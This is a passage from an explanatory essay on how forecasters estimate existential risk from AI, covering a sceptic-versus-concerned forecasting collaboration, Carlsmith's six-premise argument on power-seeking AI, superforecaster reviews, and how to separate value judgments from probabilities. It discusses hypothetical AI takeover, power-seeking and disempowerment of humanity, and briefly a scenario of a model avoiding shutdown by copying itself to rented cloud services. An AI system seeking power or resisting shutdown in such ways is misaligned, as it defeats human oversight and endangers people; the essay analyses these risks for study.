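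Even this small reduction depends on whose probability we use. People cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their own forecast on average, because they should then change it now. The expected gap is still 22.7 points if we use Yael's 31.5%, but 20.9 if we use Blake's 15%. The pair can expect to move closer only because they disagree about how likely the METR finding is. A positive finding would widen the gap, and a negative one would narrow it by making Yael less worried.

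### Strong and weak cruxes

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments, but many said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would worry them. If METR made the finding, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

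The finding would even reverse the order of some participants' forecasts. Gus, a sceptic, would go from 0.5% to 5%, because the finding would mean that developers were building systems they could hardly control. Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a powerful system with hostile aims would probably not reveal its abilities in a test, so one that did was more likely to be safe. Both reactions depend on beliefs about how AI systems would behave, not on how bad a catastrophe would be.

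Blake's answers are harder to interpret. Blake gave the finding a fairly high probability for a sceptic but would hardly react to it, expecting that testers might push a model into the behaviour under artificial conditions. Eve, another sceptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that the criteria had technically been met. The question is neutral, but some forecasters did not trust the people who would answer it to be. The wording also leaves room for disagreement. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post pointed out that avoiding shutdown could mean running spare copies on several rented cloud services or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

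Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would come to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say their estimates had halved. The median sceptic would learn nothing from that second question. For one typical pair, it would widen the expected disagreement by about 10%, because the concerned participant would change their forecast in response to the answer and the sceptic would not.

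Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. They acknowledge that participants may simply have deferred to their peers. If so, hopes or fears common in a community could spread from one member's forecast to another's, even if each person reports honestly.

Several popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. In both groups, the median person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would not change if American economic growth sped up by 2030 or if the US required AI systems to be tested before release.

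One crux was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the mathematician David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, so the crux already appears to have an answer. Under the question's rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the final decision.

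The median sceptic had given this event a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 10%. The sceptics had therefore expected more of AI in mathematics, so low expectations of AI's abilities cannot fully explain their low estimates of risk. By the participants' own forecasts, the proof should do little to settle their disagreement about risk. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' median was close to 0.1% either way.

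The low scores of the 2030 cruxes don't show that values are responsible for the rest of the gap. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, so a confident sceptic will find few questions informative. The organisers also scored each crux separately, and several surprising events together might change people's minds much more than any one of them.

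The conditional forecasts were unstable too. One question described two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37%. In hour-long forecasts, the median was 17%. The group's starting estimate lay between the two, so the disasters raised the forecast risk in the first case and lowered it in the second. Concerned participants also tended to expect little effect from new AI policies, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of political attention to AI.

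### Timing and severity

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of outcomes over a longer period. They classed six as severe. Three were human extinction caused deliberately by AI, accidentally by AI, or by people using AI. A fourth was the loss of more than half the world's population. In the last two, the median country's average life satisfaction, which was about 5.7 out of 10 in 2020–2022, fell below 4, either because people used AI to do harm or because of AI itself.

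| When a severe outcome first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a severe outcome for the median concerned participant and a 30% chance for the median sceptic. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because the median participant can be a different person in each row. On either calculation, the groups disagreed much less about severe outcomes than about existential catastrophe by 2100.

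Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

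The thousand-year totals hide a difference in what the groups expected to happen. The outcomes for 2100 show it more clearly.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction deliberately | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction accidentally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
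| Very low well-being because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI and very high well-being (above 8 out of 10) | 38% | 13.5% |

Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total for the six severe outcomes and less than 1% of the sceptics'. How far apart the groups are therefore depends partly on a value judgment about how much worse extinction is than the other outcomes. If all six are equally bad, the concerned group's medians imply about three times as much expected harm by 2100 as the sceptics'. If extinction is ten times as bad as each of the others, they imply about 20 times as much.

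These answers are also some of the best evidence that the concerned group was not exaggerating every danger. The group gave both low-well-being outcomes lower probabilities than the sceptics did, and gave the best outcome nearly three times the probability. Someone who was trying to sound alarming, or who was generally pessimistic, would be unlikely to answer this way, though a participant could still have exaggerated the risk of extinction alone.

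Forecasts of economic growth support the same conclusion. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Yet six of the 11 concerned participants thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, because it would show that people could control very capable AI. Forecasting high growth would have been a poor way for those six to spread alarm, so they probably believed their forecasts.

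### Takeover without extinction

Like the tournament's definitions, the collaboration's definition left out many futures that worried people fear. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI takeover. The commenter argued that in a typical takeover, the economy would grow enormously and the AI systems would keep some people alive. Someone who shared this view and gave takeover a 40% chance would report only 10% under the study's definition.

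The commenter described several such futures. In one, AI systems kill hundreds of millions of people or more while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and eventually own almost everything. The commenter counted both as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose control of its future, but accepted that people with different values might not think the peaceful version so bad.

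The institute replied that its concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. It also pointed to another question in the study, on the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The ratio between them is much smaller than for existential catastrophe but still large, so the difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only part of the disagreement. These figures do not answer the objection about peaceful takeovers, in which nobody need die.

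The question about AI displacing humans came closer to measuring loss of control, but it had the opposite fault, because it could include a world in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well. Some participants did not regard displacement as bad. The institute acknowledged the problem and said it would look for a better definition. One suggestion from the exchange was to ask whether AI systems could easily kill or torture people if they tried. That question describes a balance of power without requiring forecasters to say whether the resulting world is good.

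### Worldviews, motives and thresholds for action

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many disagreements about AI came from broader differences in how participants reason about the future. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Sceptics generally started from the observation that the world changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

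Teshi, a concerned participant, explained how much this starting point matters. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk of extinction is about 3% if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, and about 97% if all five must go right for it to survive. Two people can therefore be equally unsure about every step and still reach opposite conclusions, even if they care equally about the outcome.

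If the two groups differ in a general habit of reasoning, they should also differ on other subjects. One commenter on the institute's summary asked whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments everywhere or only about AI. If only about AI, the commenter suggested, they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter offered the more innocent explanation that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. Rosenberg and colleagues want to study whether the same difference between the groups appears in other debates, which would help to test these explanations.

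Motives could also affect which arguments people find convincing. A superforecaster from the 2022 tournament commented that AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters had less at stake. The commenter did not claim that superforecasters were unbiased, and superforecasters may, for instance, dislike looking gullible. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the lack of convergence raises the question of how much beliefs come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and from "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences other than evidence and reasoning. They cite research on motivated thinking and mention social incentives and personality as possible influences, but the project did not measure participants' values or motives, so it cannot estimate their effect.

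Participants' remarks suggest that some had similar thresholds for action despite their different probabilities. Gus said sceptics regarded a 1% risk as high. Another sceptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. With a world population of 8 billion, the 1% chance amounts to 48 million expected deaths. The median sceptic's forecast for an AI disaster of that size was also 1%. People on opposite sides of the debate might want the same policy, like Ana and Carla in the example of the regulator.

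A few remarks can't show how common this view was. The organisers could have tested it by asking every participant for the lowest probability of catastrophe at which they would support a particular policy, such as delaying a new AI system's release by a year. If the two groups had given similar thresholds, their disagreement over that policy would have been mainly about the facts.

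## Risk estimates that give the value judgment its own step

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration defined catastrophe by deaths or economic collapse, which excluded many futures in which AI takes control but people survive. An alternative is to forecast the loss of control first and then ask separately whether it would be a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument for existential risk into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

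| Premise | Claim | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build these systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
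| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The worry is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objective has a reason to seek power. Carlsmith sees several ways the argument could fail. Collections of specialised programs might do the work without any single system that plans. Testing might expose dangerous systems before anyone uses them, and smaller accidents might prompt governments to act. He also notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less harm than humanity losing control of its future.

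Carlsmith calls his figures unstable. His best guess ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and low and high estimates for each premise gave totals from about 1% to 40%. He also says that most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his worry about it, and he expects this to bias his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. Dividing the argument into steps does not remove such a bias, because the bias could raise his credence in each premise a little.

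### What the last premise asks

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. Like other definitions based on humanity's prospects, this one requires a value judgment. He invites readers to use their own definition.

Existential catastrophe is hard to define precisely. If it means losing the possibility of a good future, and a good future is possible as long as someone could choose it, then no catastrophe has happened under a dictator who could create a wonderful world but never will. If it means any large fall in the expected value of the future, then merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as one.

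The last premise also depends on facts about the AI systems. Some people expect all highly intelligent systems to end up with similar, and perhaps good, objectives. Carlsmith doubts that moral truth would cause this, since a program designed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. He takes other possibilities more seriously, such as systems that cooperate for strategic reasons, have happy conscious lives or share some human goals. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about the premise because they expect different kinds of AI.

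Whether humans could ever regain control is also a factual question. The Disempowerment premise already covers it by specifying that the loss is permanent, so forecasters should assume permanence when they estimate the last premise. A forecaster who lowers their credence in the last premise because people might recover counts the same doubt twice.

Carlsmith judges a loss of human power by how it happens as well as by what follows. He thinks sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately. His argument is therefore about unintended disempowerment.

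This distinction also brings judgment into the earlier Disempowerment premise. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the argument, wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that it was unclear which outcomes counted as disempowerment, and gave the example of an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith replied that the answer would depend on whether the emulations are human and how far people intended the change. He considered it borderline if people gave up power through a series of voluntary trades but would not have wanted the result on reflection. Forecasters could therefore agree about every event in such a world but disagree about whether humanity had been disempowered.

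### The superforecasters' review

Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, asked superforecasters to estimate the same six probabilities. Twenty-one answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. Open Philanthropy funded the project. Carlsmith reported the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

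The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's original credences. The last column, calculated here from the published figures, shows how much each premise contributes to the gap between the two products. A minus sign means the superforecasters gave the higher probability.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
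| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% | – |

If we replace only Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise with the superforecasters' 40%, his product falls from 5.1% to 2.2%, a drop of 3 percentage points. Making the opposite change to the superforecasters' figures raises their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, a rise of only 0.3 points. The size of the effect in percentage points thus depends on whose other answers we use. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. Carlsmith's product is about 24.6 times the superforecasters', and his last credence is 2.375 times theirs, so the last premise accounts for

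ln(2.375) / ln(24.6) ≈ 0.27

or roughly a quarter of the gap.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar failure. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They disagree much more about whether such a failure would lead to permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith thought was 40% likely and the superforecasters thought was 5% likely. Even if they agreed on the last premise, Carlsmith's overall estimate would be about ten times the superforecasters'.

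These shares separate facts from values only roughly. Some of the 27% may come from different expectations about what AI systems would be like, and some of the 65% may come from different ideas of what counts as disempowerment. But much of the disagreement is probably factual, because the biggest difference is over whether people could contain a dangerous system.

Carlsmith did not change his estimate much after seeing the review, though he said that it and other evidence had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their judgment on long-range questions. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the last premise, which he regarded as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. Treating that premise differently is reasonable, since a good forecasting record does not make someone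 an authority on what is valuable. But it does not justify dismissing their answer on disempowerment, which affects the total more.

### Why the medians do not multiply to the overall estimate

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, because each median can come from a different person, as in the adversarial collaboration.

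Suppose three people forecast two steps. The first gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%. But multiplying each person's own two probabilities gives 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. If the third person had given 90% to both steps, multiplying the medians would give 81%, while the median of the three products would still be 9%.

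When the superforecasters answered alone, their medians for the individual premises multiplied to about 0.9%, but their median overall estimate was 0.3%. By May 2023 the product was lower than the overall estimate. The overall estimate is therefore a better guide to what the group believed about the total, while the medians for individual premises are more useful for finding where its members disagreed with Carlsmith.

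The forecasters disagreed sharply about the last premise, which had a median of 40%. Of the 21 people who first answered alone, nine gave it 95% or more and eight gave it 20% or less. The median was 20% among the ten with AI expertise and 95% among the rest. The overall median was 76.5% before the discussion and 40% at the end. When a group is this divided, the median can move a long way if a few people join or change their minds, so 40% should not be read as a typical superforecaster's opinion.

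Some of the low answers may also come from misreading the questions. One person gave 5% for Disempowerment, 6% for Catastrophe and 5% for the overall risk, though their six answers multiply to less than 0.01%. Another gave 15%, 10% and 15%, though their six answers multiply to about 0.4%. Both may have given the total probability of each event without assuming the earlier premises. If the second person did so, their answer for Catastrophe should have been about 67%, which is 10% divided by 15%. Such a misreading would make a forecaster seem much less troubled by AI rule than they are.

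Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the risk in a single step. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. Assuming it did, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200, loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential. The product, 2.4%, covers a longer period and more kinds of AI failure than the six premises, so it doesn't contradict the 1%. Like the AI Impacts questions, the question combines extinction with a value judgment.

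### Other reviewers' reasons

Open Philanthropy had also collected reviews from 12 people, including philosophers and AI safety researchers. Nine gave a usable separate probability for the last premise, ranging from 50% to 98%. Their median was 90%, much closer to Carlsmith's figure than to the superforecasters'.

Only two of the 12 had main objections that directly addressed the last premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, named this premise as one of his two main disagreements with Carlsmith and put it at 50%. He gave a factual reason, that any AI systems people failed to correct would probably have only slightly different goals from ours, and a reason about values, that their goals might be better than human ones. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, gave the premise 80%, also for a reason about values. He thought that in some of these futures, people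 ought to have given the AI systems power but had not.

Even the reasons about values depend partly on facts. For example, whether people should share power with an AI system may depend on whether the system is conscious and how it would treat them. Also, three reasons from two reviewers cannot explain why so many superforecasters gave low answers.

Aschenbrenner's other main disagreement was about whether people could correct a failure. He argued that competition usually keeps powerful agents in check, even when their aims conflict with everyone else's, and gave China and Amazon as examples. Carlsmith replied that competition among humans has not helped chimpanzees. He imagined a world dominated by unconscious AI systems, each trying to maximize clicks for a different website, where no system could defeat the others but humans could no longer compete with any of them.

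In this example, the separate premises would let Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith study whether competition would protect people without deciding what a good future would be. They would need to decide that only when judging how bad a world devoted to website clicks would be. Most people would presumably call that world a catastrophe, so the answer might change only if the systems had worthwhile lives or goals.

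Comparing two of the other reviewers shows the benefit of a separate premise most clearly. David Thorstad, a philosopher, put the total risk at 0.00002%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, put it at 65%. Both gave 98% to the last premise, about how bad permanent disempowerment would be, so it explains almost none of the more than three-million-fold difference between their totals. They differed mainly on alignment difficulty, which Thorstad put at 0.1% and Kokotajlo at 75%, and on disempowerment, which they put at 0.5% and 95%. Someone who saw only the totals might have suspected that the two had very different values.

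This comparison still doesn't rule out that values influenced the earlier answers. A person who dreads disempowerment might also overestimate how hard AI systems are to control. Giving the value judgment its own premise shows readers where values should enter the estimate, but values can still affect the other premises.

### Does multiplying steps make the total too low?

Critics argue that multi-step estimates make an event look less likely than it is. Carlsmith discusses this problem, which Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". One danger is that people estimate the later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, two steps towards catastrophe each have a 90% chance, and if they are not, each has a 10% chance. Each step is 50% likely on its own, and multiplying the two gives 25%.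 But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second rises to 82% and the correct chance of both is 41%.

People may also hesitate to state very high probabilities. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the chance of all six is 74%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each one 85% arrives at 38%. The same caution can make the overall estimate too high when a step is unlikely, since reporting 5% instead of 1% for that step makes the estimate five times too high.

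Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected to the structure of the argument on these grounds. He thought that Carlsmith should multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive, much as Teshi later argued in the adversarial collaboration. In his review, Soares combined several premises and gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

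Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the total at 30%, had a related objection. He thought Carlsmith's premises encourage people to ask whether a particular AI system will take control, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. For example, if 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

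Carlsmith replied that Lifland's approach was too broad if it meant forecasting whether humanity reaches a nearly ideal future, because that would also require forecasting human misuse of AI, dangers unrelated to AI, and merely mediocre futures. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that even a forecast limited to obvious catastrophes requires some idea of which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

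Lifland's approach could also make it harder to separate values from probabilities. He described the ultimate goal as AI systems "filling the universe with value", and forecasters cannot assess that without first deciding what is valuable. Asking only whether anyone will deploy a system that disempowers humanity avoids most of that difficulty and still prompts forecasters to consider the number of developers.

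Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps to reduce the effect of having many. He gave 65% to the relevant AI systems becoming possible, 35% to alignment being difficult and 20% to the systems disempowering people on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also rewrote the argument as a list of what must go right and got the same result.

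Shorter arguments can make it harder to separate beliefs from values. The last step in Carlsmith's three-step version, like the last step in Soares's, combines the probability of disempowerment with the judgment that it would be catastrophic. A forecaster who gives this step 20% might think disempowerment is unlikely or that it would not be very bad. Organisers who want fewer steps could combine the factual ones and keep the value judgment separate.

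Carlsmith also notes that the product of his probabilities is a lower limit on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added one or two percentage points for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The last premise can explain little of this increase, because raising its probability from 95% to 100% would bring the original total to only 5.4%. The rest must have come from higher probabilities for the earlier premises or from routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

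### Keeping severity out of the probability

Later work has kept disempowerment and catastrophe as separate claims, including *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates Carlsmith's argument. Unlike Carlsmith, the 2026 paper states each premise without assuming the earlier ones. That is suitable for discussing whether the claims are true, but multiplying their probabilities would count the same doubts repeatedly. Carlsmith's credence in disempowerment, for example, is 40% if the earlier premises hold but only 5.4% without that assumption. If he multiplied the unconditional probabilities of all six premises, the result would be about 0.003% instead of 5.1%.

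Even when catastrophe is a separate premise, forecasters give it a single probability that depends on both facts and values. To separate the two further, forecasters could estimate the probability of several neutrally described outcomes after disempowerment, and each reader could then decide how bad each outcome would be. In the invented example in the next table, Ines and Omar agree about the facts but disagree about how much of the future's value each outcome would destroy.

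| Outcome after disempowerment | Probability | Value lost, Ines | Value lost, Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious AI systems kill or imprison nearly everyone | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| People live comfortably but control nothing, and the AI systems are unconscious | 35% | 90% | 30% |
| People live comfortably but control nothing, and the AI systems have happy conscious lives | 25% | 70% | 0% |

If a catastrophe means losing more than half of the future's value, Ines gives the last premise 100% and Omar gives it 40%. Their answers are about as far apart as Carlsmith's and the superforecasters', even though they expect the same events. A disagreement about facts alone could produce a similar gap. If Omar came to think the first outcome had a 95% chance, his answer would rise to 95% without any change in his values.

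The table also records losses that a yes-or-no premise ignores. Omar doesn't regard comfortable powerlessness under unconscious AI as a catastrophe, but he still thinks it would destroy 30% of the future's value. On average, he expects disempowerment to destroy

0.40 × 100% + 0.35 × 30% + 0.25 × 0% = 50.5%

of that value, compared with 89% for Ines. With Carlsmith's 5.4% chance of disempowerment, the expected loss is 2.7% of the future's value for Omar and 4.8% for Ines.
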